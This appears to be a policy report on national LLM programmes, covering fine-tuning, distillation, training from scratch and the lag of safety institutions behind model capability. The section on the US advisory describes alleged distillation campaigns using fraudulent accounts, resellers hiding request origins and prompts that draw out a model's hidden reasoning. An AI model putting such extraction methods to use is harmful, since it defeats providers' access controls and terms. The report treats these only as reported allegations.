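Even a successful fine-tuning project may not lead to another. At the Kazakh government's request, the Institute of Smart Systems and Artificial Intelligence (ISSAI) at Nazarbayev University built KazLLM from Llama 3.1 between April and December 2024. A telecoms company lent it eight Nvidia servers, which cut one round of training from three years on an older server to 50 days, according to Nazarbayev University. ISSAI (2026) describes building national expertise as one of the project's main goals. Yet after it transferred the model to Astana Hub, a technology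 park, nobody asked it to develop KazLLM further. ISSAI estimates that new models appear roughly every six months, so a team that stops for a year has much to relearn.

Fine-tuning alone can therefore produce a developer that is good at adapting whatever base model comes next, if the government keeps the team together, but not one that can train the next model unaided.

### Distilling a stronger model

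Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the one learning from it the student. In the simplest method, the developer throws out the teacher's bad answers and fine-tunes the student on the rest. Ng and colleagues used Gemma and Qwen models this way to generate 5 million of SEA-LION's training examples.

A developer that has the teacher's weights can get more out of each example. At every point in a text, a language model gives each possible next token a probability. The developer can train the student to match all these probabilities, usually by minimising

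L = Σ p(v) × log(p(v) / q(v))

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. L is zero when the two models agree. If the teacher gives "river" a probability of 60 per cent and "stream" 35 per cent, the student learns that both are good choices, whereas a written answer would contain only one of them. Commercial services reveal few or none of these probabilities, so the method works best with an open-weight teacher.

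Singapore used this method in May 2026 for SEA-LION version 4.5, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned from a 397-billion-parameter one. AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* states that the further training consisted only of distillation and merging. For version 4.8, the student wrote its own answers and the teacher scored them token by token, which lets the student learn from its own mistakes.

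Distillation can be very cheap. In 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a Qwen model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes this and similar projects, which Reuters found by reviewing more than 300 Chinese documents. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because one expensive query could be used repeatedly.

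In distillation, a student model learns mainly what the training questions cover, so it may do well on familiar school mathematics and badly on problems the teacher model was never asked. A small student may also lack the capacity to reproduce everything a large teacher can do. Benchmarks can hide these gaps if the developer picked training questions that resemble the tests. The teacher's answers also contain almost nothing about how its developer cleaned the data, chose the design or dealt with failed runs. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

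### The American advisory and China's reply

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale since late 2024. Their advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. It called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

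The agencies alleged that Moonshot had collected millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT for its Kimi models, and that Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. They described fraudulent accounts, resellers that hid where requests came from, and prompts that got models to output their hidden reasoning. They also pointed out that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 left out the cost of data obtained through distillation. They said the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than that Beijing ordered them.

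American companies had made similar complaints before. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and said distillation is a neutral technique that companies everywhere use. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson added that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The spokesperson also threatened countermeasures if the US government acted against Chinese firms. The foreign ministry attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance",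 according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

The two governments disagree less about the technique than these statements suggest. In its announcement, which appeared in Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*, the American government accepted that distillation is a valid training method. It objects to how the companies got access and to their use of the answers to build competing products, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict.

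Sources disagree about how far distillation explains China's progress. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

For DeepSeek, at least, the second view fits the published record better. Billions of tokens from a teacher are about a thousandth of the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. Claude's answers also could not have taught DeepSeek's engineers to keep V3's training run so stable. Distillation may still explain much of the companies' progress in reasoning and coding, where a fairly small set of good examples can help a lot. Outsiders cannot measure how much it explains without seeing the training data.

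For a company that already pre-trains its own models, distillation saves time, and the company can continue its own research if it loses access to the teacher model. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said of Chinese developers that "they can never get ahead of us" by distilling American models, but that would be true only of a company that did nothing else.

A programme that relied entirely on an American teacher model would be in a weaker position. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models might not last as companies got better at detecting distillation. The September advisory urged companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. A small national programme might not notice that the answers it was training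 on had got worse.

Most programmes can avoid this problem by using an open-weight teacher, as Singapore does, because open-weight models can be used without fake accounts. They would still need a better teacher for each better model, so distillation alone does not make them independent either.

### Training from scratch

The share of model projects that train from scratch may be rising, but the figures are inconsistent. CNAS put the share at about 40 per cent by mid-2026 and called this a new high. In the January data it was 34 per cent, or 42 per cent if the four projects that used both methods are included. The mid-2026 index lists 21 from-scratch projects out of about 60 model projects, which is about 35 per cent. CNAS may have left out projects that do not disclose their methods when it calculated the 40 per cent.

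About two-thirds of the from-scratch models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Moonshot's Kimi K3. CNAS considers all the from-scratch models far behind the frontier.

A team that has trained a model from scratch has its own record of what worked and what failed, from the choice of tokenizer to the final run, so it can train another of similar size without asking anyone. Of the three routes, only training from scratch reliably gives a team this ability.

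However, training a small model teaches a team only part of what it needs to know to train a large one. Singapore trained the first SEA-LION models from scratch in 2023. The largest had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 980 billion tokens, which implies about 4 × 10²² FLOP, an eightieth of what DeepSeek used for V3. A team can finish a run of that size without encountering the hardware failures and loss spikes that disrupt larger ones.

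Followers also still rely on many foreign inputs. The chips and much of the training software are usually American, and synthetic data may come from a foreign model. The published methods are foreign too, but a team keeps them once it has learned to use them.

The total cost of a programme differs less between training from scratch and fine-tuning than the cost of the training run does. According to Chavez's 2024 article, GPT-NL, a Dutch model trained from scratch, had a budget of about $15 million, and Taiwan's Llama-based TAIDE had $7.4 million. A fine-tuning run on the scale of SEA-LION's costs tens of thousands of dollars, so most of TAIDE's money probably went on staff, data and repeated experiments. A government that already pays for these might find that training a small model from scratch adds only a modest expense.

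### Kazakhstan's largest model

A label such as "domestic" can hide a lot of foreign help. Kazakhstan unveiled AlemLLM in July 2025 as the largest Kazakh-language model, with 247 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active. In the model card, the technology park Astana Hub describes AlemLLM as a model it "customized" with technical support from 01.AI, a Chinese company. The card does not name a base model.

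CNAS says AlemLLM was reportedly built on a proprietary Chinese model. El.kz's *Kazakhstan unveils Kazakh-language AI model* (2025) reports that AlemLLM's developers created it on the "YuAI Lightning" platform during a visit by Lee. That name is probably a garbled version of Yi-Lightning, 01.AI's own model.

Astana Hub's benchmark results allow a rough comparison between AlemLLM and KazLLM. On tests in Kazakh, AlemLLM averaged 82.6 per cent and Yi-Lightning 81.2, while KazLLM averaged 76.6 and the Llama model of the same size 63.9. If Yi-Lightning was the base for AlemLLM, customising it added only 1.4 points, whereas ISSAI's work on KazLLM added 12.7. The comparison is a little unfair to Astana Hub, because a stronger base leaves less room for improvement. Still, the results suggest that Kazakhstan can get a better model from a project that teaches its engineers less.

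The government's AI platform, run by NITEC, lists a third national model, Sherkala, which also builds on Llama 3.1. Engineers from Abu Dhabi helped to make it. Kazakhstan's three national models come from three different teams, and none of them shows that a Kazakh team can pre-train a large model unaided.

### Abu Dhabi builds its own base

The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi released its first K2 Think model in September 2025. The model had 32 billion parameters and used Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 as its base. In December the university's Institute of Foundation Models released its own base model, K2-V2, with 70 billion parameters. The following month it released K2 Think V2, built on K2-V2 instead of Qwen.

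Much of what the engineers had learned on Qwen carried over. MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026) reports that they reused the same basic recipe, a form of two-stage reinforcement learning. They ran about 200 steps with answers of up to 32,000 tokens, then 50 more with answers of up to 64,000. The new model scored four points higher on the Artificial Analysis index than K2-V2 had before this training.

The institute must have started on K2-V2 before it released the first K2 Think, because three months is too short for a team to learn pre-training and finish a 70-billion-parameter base model. Its engineers had also already worked on Jais, an Arabic language model. Qwen probably let them practise on reasoning while their own base model was unfinished. The dates therefore do not quite fit a pattern of borrowing first and building later, since the institute already had absorptive capacity, which made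 the borrowing more useful.

The university calls the model "fully sovereign". It has its own base model, although some of the science training questions came from an Nvidia dataset. It is less clearly independent of foreign engineers. MBZUAI (2026) announced the model jointly with the American chip company Cerebras, and the institute has staff in Paris, Silicon Valley and Abu Dhabi. The institute can evidently train its next model, but the Emirates could lose much of that ability if those staff took other jobs.

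### Singapore gives up training from scratch

Singapore went in the opposite direction. After the first version of SEA-LION, it built every later one on a foreign model.

| Version | Year | Starting point | Further training in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2023 | Random parameters | 980 billion tokens |
| 2 | 2024 | Llama 3 | Continued pre-training, then instruction tuning |
| 3 | 2024 | Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 | 200 billion tokens, then instruction tuning |
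| 4 | 2025 | Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 | About 500 billion tokens for Gemma, 100 billion for Qwen |
| 4.5 | 2026 | Qwen 3.6 | Distillation and merging only |
| 4.8 | 2026 | Nemotron 3 | 150 billion tokens for the smaller model, 33.5 billion for the larger, then distillation |

*OpenSeal* (2026), a paper on another Southeast Asian model, gives the token counts for version 4. According to China Daily (2025), Alibaba provided the Qwen base for that version and technical support for the later stages of training, while the Singaporean team handled regional data, optimisation and evaluation.

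Singapore's switch from training a model from scratch to building on Llama 3 made financial sense. Meta had trained Llama 3 on about fifteen times as many tokens as Singapore could give its own model, then released it for free. Continuing to train from scratch would have cost more and produced a worse model. Sweden seems to have reached a similar conclusion, since its GPT-SW3 family includes some models trained from scratch and others based on Llama 3.

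In *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*, Tan (2025), a Singaporean minister, said that SEA-LION was "not a frontier model competing on the global leaderboards". Tan listed research skills and AI talent among the aims of the S$70 million programme that pays for the model.

By that measure the programme has done fairly well. The team has used base models from Meta, Google, Alibaba and Nvidia within three years, and it has its own benchmark for judging which suits the region best. Few governments could do that. This ability is an example of what Cohen and Levinthal called absorptive capacity, and training version 1 probably helped the team develop it.

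Adapting an existing model is a different skill from training one from scratch, though. Singapore's engineers have practised adaptation for more than two years, while the methods for pre-training large models have advanced. They could probably train another 7-billion-parameter model from scratch. It is unclear whether they could train a much larger one, and SEA-LION's good benchmark scores are not evidence either way.

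### If fewer developers publish their weights

Programmes that adapt foreign models depend on other developers continuing to publish good ones. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen accounted for 19 of the 36 uses in the January data. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the company's Muse Spark model "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing". Before Meta added safeguards, the model's chemical and biological abilities had crossed the company's threshold for high risk. Alibaba has also signalled a more closed approach, according to Chavez's 2026 article.

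Chavez suggests that a shortage of freely available models could lead some countries to train from scratch, and CNAS says that fear of being cut off is already leading countries to do so. In Europe, Switzerland's Apertus, Spain's ALIA and the EU's OpenEuroLLM all took this approach in 2025, while the index recorded no new project built on a Mistral model after Poland's PLLuM that February. But governments started the three from-scratch projects while Llama and Qwen were freely available, so an actual shortage cannot have caused them.

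Changing supplier is much easier. Singapore's move from Qwen to Nemotron took 114 hours on 32 Nvidia H200 chips for the smaller model and 187 hours for the larger, excluding the final stages of training. At $3 per chip-hour, that comes to less than $30,000. The larger model's score on SEA-HELM still rose from 49 to 63. Google, Mistral, several Chinese developers and many national programmes also publish weights. SEA-LION already has a variant built on Apertus, according to GovInsider's *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*.

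A tighter supply would therefore probably push a few well-funded countries, such as South Korea, Japan and India, to train larger models, which other countries would then adapt. The change would be hardest on countries that have only ever fine-tuned. They could keep the models they had already downloaded, but these would gradually fall behind. Many would look for a foreign partner before trying to train from scratch, and Kazakhstan's arrangement with 01.AI is a likely template.

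## Whether safety institutions followed borrowed technology in earlier industries

A country that gets its AI from a foreign partner, as Kazakhstan apparently did, may not get the partner's safety methods too. The argument's third claim, that safety practice lags behind the ability to train models, assumes that it usually won't. AI is too new for us to know whether this is right, but countries have long imported dangerous technology, and in at least one industry safety inspectors were in place before the plant was.

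### The latecomer's disadvantage

The Chinese-Australian economist Yang Xiaokai thought that starting late, which Gerschenkron considered an advantage, could do a country lasting harm. In a 2003 paper with Jeffrey Sachs and Woo Wing Thye, Yang argued that latecomers can copy technology much more easily than institutions, because reform threatens people who already hold power. They therefore copy technology first and grow quickly. That growth removes the pressure to reform, and officials use their control of the state to enrich themselves, which Yang called state opportunism.

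Justin Yifu Lin, later the World Bank's chief economist, replied in the same issue of the journal with *后发优势与后发劣势* ("Latecomer's advantage and latecomer's disadvantage"). He pointed out that India had inherited a British-style constitution and grown more slowly than China, while Japan and Singapore had reached American incomes without completing the reforms Yang wanted. He concluded that constitutional reform was neither necessary nor sufficient for growth. He also doubted that a country could carry out such reform before its economy developed. A written constitution restrains a ruler only if other groups are strong enough to enforce it, and such groups tend to emerge as the economy develops.

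Lin thought the best institutions for a country depend on its stage of development. In the early years of reform, many places in China built marketplaces that ended up deserted because there was too little trade. Lin blamed bad institutions mostly on bad industrial strategy. A poor country that insists on building capital-intensive industries has to protect firms that could not survive competition, and the protection brings subsidies, favouritism and corruption.

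Yang replied in *经济改革和宪政转轨* ("Economic reform and constitutional transition") that the rules of the game matter more than any strategy played under them. Yang saw Meiji Japan as a success because it had copied patents, elections and private enterprise along with the machinery. Russia reformed its constitution in the 1990s, once it had little left to gain from copying, whereas China still had plenty to copy and could put reform off. Yang also borrowed Amartya Sen's argument that India, despite poor growth, had suffered no large famine since independence, while China had one of the worst in its history in 1959.

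The famine argument is the part of the exchange most relevant to safety. A political system that is mediocre at producing growth can still be good at preventing disasters, because voters and newspapers punish a government that lets one happen.

Neither economist was writing about safety inspectors, but both arguments suggest that a borrowed technology will arrive before its regulator. Their other predictions differ. If Yang is right, a government that profits from the technology will put off regulating it, especially where few people can challenge the state. If Lin is right, regulation should improve as a country gets richer, and the worst gaps should appear in industries that the state props up, because a ministry that has to protect a factory from foreign competitors is unlikely to want an inspector to close it. A frontier model programme in a country short of capital is the sort of industry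 Lin warned against.

### Pollution rules at lower incomes

Some rules spread fairly quickly. *Trade, Technology, and the Environment* (2011), by the economists Mary Lovely and David Popp, examines when 39 countries began to limit sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides from coal-fired power stations. Later adopters introduced these limits at lower incomes than the first adopters had. By then, other countries had developed the equipment that removes the gases, so a government could require it at a lower cost. Access to foreign technology through trade also led developing countries to act sooner.

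This fits Lin's view that regulation follows development, though it suggests that latecomers can regulate before they are as rich as the pioneers were. It also suggests that AI regulators will find it easier to require tests that others have already built. However, these are the dates of laws, which power stations may not follow in practice. A station can install a scrubber, for example, and then switch it off to save money.

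### Nuclear power in the United Arab Emirates

Civil nuclear power has the most elaborate system for newcomers. The International Atomic Energy Agency advises them to proceed in three phases, set out in its *Milestones Approach*. In the first phase, a government decides whether it wants nuclear power. In the second, it establishes the legal framework and the regulator, before it invites bids or negotiates a contract for a plant. In the third, it builds the plant. The process takes about 10 to 15 years.

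A government starting a nuclear power programme has to deal with 19 issues in each phase, from the electricity grid to radioactive waste. A companion safety guide lists 200 safety-related actions, according to GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards. The IAEA notes that many countries new to nuclear power want a reactor design that a more experienced country has already licensed. This lets an inexperienced regulator get help from one that knows the design.

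The UAE followed this order closely. In its 2008 nuclear policy, the government called an independent regulator the "cornerstone" of a safe programme, Nuclear Engineering International reported. In September 2009 the president issued a law creating the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR). Later that year the government set up ENEC, the company that would build the plant, according to FANR (2019). The Belfer Center's *Independent regulator to monitor UAE nuclear power* describes the regulator's powers, including the power to halt construction and decide whether the plant would ever start.

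The UAE's nuclear regulator, FANR, approved construction of the country's first two reactors at Barakah on 17 July 2012. More than 200 staff and international experts had spent over 150 person-years reviewing the 9,000-page application, according to a presentation published by ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste. The design came from South Korea, where a reference plant was already under construction.

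ENEC applied for an operating licence in March 2015, and its operating subsidiary received one for the first reactor in February 2020, more than ten years after the regulator, FANR, was created. ENEC's *FANR, Barakah Nuclear Energy Plant, Unit 1 Operating License* reports over 310 inspections by FANR, some of them in the United States and South Korea, and 42 missions and reviews by international bodies. ENEC has an interest in a flattering account, and the number of inspections does not show how strict they were, but the nearly five-year review suggests that approval was not automatic. All four reactors have since entered commercial operation, and FANR had carried out more than 496 inspections by the time the fourth did so, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Unit 4 of Abu Dhabi's Barakah Nuclear Energy Plant begins commercial operations*.

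This order is hard to reconcile with either economist's view. The UAE regulated nuclear power before its nuclear industry had grown, and without first becoming a constitutional republic. Yang could fairly object that a president who creates a regulator by decree can also abolish it, and that the state also owns ENEC. Foreign inspectors and suppliers partly made up for the missing domestic checks, much as Gerschenkron's banks made up for missing private capital.

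The UAE is also an easy case, because it could afford to hire experienced foreigners. By 2024, only two newcomer countries that had used the IAEA's approach were operating reactors. World Nuclear News' *IAEA updates SMR guidance for newcomer countries* reports that about 30 countries were considering or planning a first plant. Haddad, in *IAEA Support to Member States and the Milestones Approach*, counted ten reactors under construction in newcomer countries, including Bangladesh, Türkiye and Egypt. Those countries' regulators will be a better test of whether the system works without the UAE's wealth.

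### High-containment laboratories

Biosafety level 4 (BSL-4) laboratories, which handle lethal, contagious pathogens such as Ebola that have few or no treatments, have spread with much less preparation. King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* counted 69 of them in 27 countries, with 51 operating, 3 under construction and 15 planned.

The researchers scored each country's laws in three areas. Biosafety rules aim to prevent accidental release, and biosecurity rules aim to prevent theft and deliberate misuse. Dual-use rules cover legitimate research whose results someone could turn into a weapon. Twenty-one of the 27 countries scored high on biosafety and 12 on biosecurity, but only Canada scored high on dual-use research. The table gives some of the scores.

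| Country | Biosafety (out of 20) | Biosecurity (out of 18) | Dual-use research (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 20 | 17 | 9 |
| United States | 19 | 18 | 5 |
| China | 18 | 15 | 0 |
| Singapore | 18 | 13 | 0 |
| Brazil | 18 | 9 | 1 |
| Kazakhstan | 16 | 13 | 1 |
| South Africa | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| India | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Brazil, Kazakhstan and South Africa score at least as high on biosafety as Switzerland (16), so a country can pass good laws without being rich. Saudi Arabia's score shows that rich countries don't always pass them. The table also seems at first to support Lin's view over Yang's, since India, the constitutional latecomer in their dispute, scores far below China and Singapore.

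But the scores measure written rules, and a government can pass a law without enforcing it. China's State Council issued biosafety regulations for laboratories in 2004. In 2019 a brucellosis outbreak affected a veterinary research institute in Lanzhou and the surrounding area, and by November 2020 health officials had reported 10,528 cases. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) links the outbreak to expired disinfectant. The King's College researchers say that their scores do not measure compliance, and that the scores miss laboratories with stricter practices than the law requires.

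Many countries have built high-containment laboratories before adopting rules to govern them. Côte d'Ivoire was building its BSL-4 laboratory when it scored 3 out of 20 on biosafety. Gregory Koblentz, a co-author of the King's College report, said that some countries had built laboratories "without local regulations or meaningful oversight", according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Research with exotic viruses risks a deadly outbreak, scientists warn* (2023). India expanded its network of BSL-3 laboratories, the next level down, before it had a standard way to assess them. Researchers have since developed one, according to the editorial *Insights in biosafety and biosecurity 2024/2025*.

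The gap is widest in Africa. Garbuglia and colleagues report that 34 African countries have at least one BSL-3 laboratory, and 32 of those countries lack biosafety regulations, legislation or mandatory training. Foreign governments helped build some of these laboratories. China, for example, helped Sierra Leone build its first permanent one in 2015, during the Ebola emergency.

A donor can bring good safety practice to a laboratory without changing the country's laws. CSET's *Mapping Biosafety Level 3 Laboratories by Publications* describes how the US Agency for International Development supported the safety of tuberculosis laboratories in Kyrgyzstan and Zambia, which also trained local staff. Such help makes an accident less likely while it lasts. If the donor leaves and no domestic law requires the laboratory to replace its filters, replacement depends on whether the director chooses to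 do it and can find the money.

Accidents may have prompted some governments to adopt biosafety rules. Garbuglia and colleagues list six escapes of the SARS virus from laboratories in 2003: one in Singapore, one in Taiwan and four from a single laboratory in China. China introduced biosafety regulations the next year, and by 2023 all three places scored 18 out of 20 on biosafety. All three might have passed such rules anyway, as countries without a SARS escape did. On dual-use research, which had played no part in the accidents, Taiwan scored 3 out of 10, and Singapore and China scored 0.

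Testing an AI model for dangerous capabilities is more like dual-use review than biosafety, because both address the risk that someone else could misuse the results of legitimate work. Most of the rich countries that pioneered these laboratories have weak dual-use rules, with France scoring 1 out of 10 and Japan 2. A latecomer that copied their rules would therefore have the same gap.

### Why nuclear rules travelled better

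In 2018, when it had no nuclear power plant, Saudi Arabia hosted an IAEA review of its preparations for nuclear power (IAEA 2018). Five years later it was planning a BSL-4 laboratory while it had almost no biosafety law. The contrast suggests that whether safety institutions follow a borrowed technology depends on how the industry works as well as on the country's wealth or constitution. However, one country is weak evidence, and hosting a review does not prove that a country has a good regulator.

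Countries new to nuclear power depend on a few suppliers, whose governments can block exports. American law requires a formal cooperation agreement before companies can sell reactors or their main components abroad. The UAE signed one with the United States in 2009, according to the UAE government's *Nuclear energy*, and its Korean reactors use technology that originated in America. A pathogen laboratory is much easier to build without anyone's permission. Many companies supply the ventilation and safety cabinets, and the pathogens may come from local patients.

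Treaties seem to help mainly when somebody checks compliance. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons requires members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections, though inspectors check whether nuclear material is being diverted to weapons, not whether reactors are safe. All 27 countries in the King's College survey have ratified the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. Twenty-five of them submit its annual declarations, but only nine make these public.

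Nuclear projects also undergo outside safety reviews at a set stage. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which the industry founded after the Chernobyl disaster, reviews new plants before they start. WANO's *Industry Guideline Pre Operational Safety Reviews* (2025) describes a similar IAEA review, ideally held within the six months before a plant first loads fuel. WANO reviewed the first Barakah reactor in November 2019, three months before FANR granted the licence. Inspectors at that stage can still prevent an accident, and the plant's owner badly wants their approval.

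Laboratories have an international standard for managing biological risks, ISO 35001, but Garbuglia and colleagues found that few use it and that in some places laboratories can be licensed without it. There is also no complete global register of high-containment laboratories. Estimates of the number of BSL-4 laboratories range from 43, by the World Health Organization, to 110.

Supplier liability probably did little to spread nuclear safety to other countries. The international liability conventions direct claims for nuclear damage to the plant's operator, which reduces the legal risk to the reactor's builder. Suppliers do have a commercial reason to care about safety, since an accident at any plant can reduce their orders worldwide. That reason is weaker for a company that makes laboratory ventilation, because few people would blame it for an outbreak.

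### Where AI differs

FANR could base its rules on international safety standards and send inspectors to factories that made parts for a known design. An AI regulator in a country new to training capable models has no comparable standards or design to work from. It can borrow tests and read what the leading developers promise to do, but governments have not agreed how much help with a nerve agent makes a model too dangerous to release. It would also struggle to hire experienced people. The nuclear industry had been training inspectors for half a century before the UAE needed any, whereas few public bodies have tested frontier models for even three years.

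AI also moves too fast for the nuclear timetable. A regulator has ten years to prepare only if the technology takes ten years to build, and Sarvam AI moved from fine-tuning to training from scratch in ten months.

Once a reactor is running, its regulator can still inspect it, order repairs or shut it down. Nobody can do this to the downloaded copies of an open-weight model, so regulation has to rely almost entirely on inspection before release. A closed model that runs on the developer's own servers is more like a reactor, because the developer can withdraw it.

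AI is not the only technology that can cause harm across borders. A virus can escape from a laboratory in one country and kill people in another, yet *Assessing global pandemic risks from emerging infectious diseases* notes that no global body regulates how laboratories apply the World Health Organization's guidance. The shared danger has evidently not been enough to produce international inspection. But a laboratory leak usually infects people nearby first, which gives local voters a reason to complain. A model trained in one country could help a criminal in a second attack a hospital in a third, and the people who paid for the training might never hear of the attack. AI may therefore create less of the domestic pressure that can follow an accident.

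Suppliers of advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to nuclear reactor suppliers. The United States has already attached security and reporting conditions to chip sales in Abu Dhabi, and some proposals modelled on nuclear arrangements would use such conditions to require safety oversight. This could influence a government that wants ten thousand chips, but it would do little about fine-tuning, which needs only a few dozen rented ones.

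## Safety practice in state-backed model programmes

The United Arab Emirates had a nuclear regulator before it had a company to build reactors, but in AI the models came first. Falcon 180B came out in September 2023, and the country did not announce a national laboratory for testing AI models until May 2026. India announced an AI safety institute in January 2025 but had not formally constituted it by October 2026, seven months after Sarvam AI released models trained from scratch.

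Both delays fit the claim that safety practice lags behind the ability to train models. But developers and public testing bodies need to be assessed separately, because a developer can test its models carefully in a country that has no such body, and where one exists, it may have no power over what local developers release.

### Which countries have a public tester

Membership of an international network of testing bodies is a quick but rough guide to which states have AI safety institutions. The network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* reports that members later renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science at a meeting in San Diego, where Britain became its coordinator. UK AISI's *International evaluation best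 practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The table compares membership as of July 2026 with the record of state-backed programmes in ten countries. The last column gives the latest known position as of early December 2026.

| Country | State-backed model trained from scratch | Network member | Public testing body |
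|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | A.X K1 and others | Yes | AI safety institute |
| Japan | LLM-jp | Yes | AI safety institute |
| Singapore | First SEA-LION (2023) only | Yes | AI safety institute |
| Spain | ALIA | Through the EU | EU AI Office |
| Switzerland | Apertus | No | None known |
| India | Sarvam 105B, Chariot-1 | No | Institute announced but not formally constituted by October |
| United Arab Emirates | Falcon, K2-V2 | No | Security and compliance laboratory |
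| Saudi Arabia | Unclear (ALLaM) | No | None known |
| Kazakhstan | None confirmed | No | None known |
| Brazil | None confirmed | No | None known |

India, the UAE and Switzerland all train models from scratch without belonging to the network. Switzerland is a high-capacity state, so the lack of a safety institute is not always a sign of weak government.

Stanford HAI counted 74 AI models from the Middle East and North Africa by 2025, 21 from South Asia and 2 from Latin America and the Caribbean, and considers these figures conservative. No country in these regions belongs to the network.

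Membership does not prove that a country can test for severe risks. Britain's institute tests for them, but most other members have tended to work on more everyday risks. In a joint exercise in 2025, for example, Singapore's institute led tests of whether AI agents leaked private data or assisted fraud, while Britain's led those on cyber security. Kenya's membership is weak evidence that it could run either kind of test alone.

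The network's first guidance document, completed in July 2026, covers setting test objectives, choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and "elicitation", which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. If elicitation is poor, testers may conclude that a dangerous model is harmless. Members also published essays on testing whole AI systems (Singapore), which details evaluators should keep secret (Canada) and what to prioritise with limited resources (France). This guidance on method is useful groundwork, but it cannot show whether a particular national model is safe.

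A frontier safety institution also needs standing, which even South Korea's institute may lack. It is part of a research body that reports to the science ministry, which also runs the national model contest. Safety may have influenced the expert reviews in the August round, but it was not a separate criterion, and a team could not fail on safety the way Motif failed on usability.

### India, the Gulf states, Kazakhstan and Brazil

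India planned an AI Safety Institute with a central hub, and with universities and companies taking on individual projects, according to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025). Reports differ on whether the institute has been established. Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) stated in September that the government had established it. Two weeks later, Sudeep Shrivastava, the IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer, referred to its "formal constitution" as still to come, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). Shrivastava's account is the better evidence because the mission is setting up the institute. It also fits the headline of an opinion piece from the week before, Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026).

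The mission has started 13 projects on safe and trusted AI and intends to add more once the institute exists. But Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark". A country can use foreign benchmarks, though, much as Sarvam AI based its rules of conduct on those of frontier developers.

Independent testing will be harder to arrange, because the IndiaAI Mission pays for the country's models and is also incubating the institute that should test them. An evaluator who found that Sarvam's trillion-parameter model could help with a cyberattack would be reporting a problem with the mission's most prominent grant. FANR, the Emirati nuclear regulator, had a similar conflict of interest in overseeing a state-owned plant, but it had the legal power to stop construction.

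India's AI guidelines of November 2025 rely mostly on existing laws and sector regulators. Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs an Indian technology company, defended this approach to Business Standard, arguing that India mainly uses other countries' models. Mangalwedhe would reconsider if an Indian laboratory trained a model at frontier scale or if an AI system caused systemic harm. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, of the testing company AiEnsured, wanted a regulator with the power to require tests of high-risk and frontier models and to delay their release.

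Mangalwedhe's approach would spare start-ups some paperwork, but frontier scale is a poor trigger for testing because the frontier keeps moving and a model well behind it can still cause serious harm. India has already spent twenty months on the institute, which suggests it would also need to start building its testing body long before a model reached the trigger.

Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reported in November that the Indian government might ask critical sectors such as defence and aerospace to prefer Indian models and avoid foreign frontier systems. Unless the armed forces ran private tests first, Indian models would then be used in some of the country's most sensitive work without the outside testing that the best-known American models receive.

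The UAE has moved faster on testing, although its new laboratory has a different purpose from Britain's institute. The Cyber Security Council governs the National AI Test and Validation Lab, which uses technology from Cisco and Open Innovation AI and is already operating, according to Open Innovation AI's press release (2026). The laboratory tests systems for weaknesses such as data leaks, tampered weights and agents that misuse their tools, and awards a national certification mark to those that pass. The listed checks mostly protect the organisation that uses an AI system, and none tests whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon.

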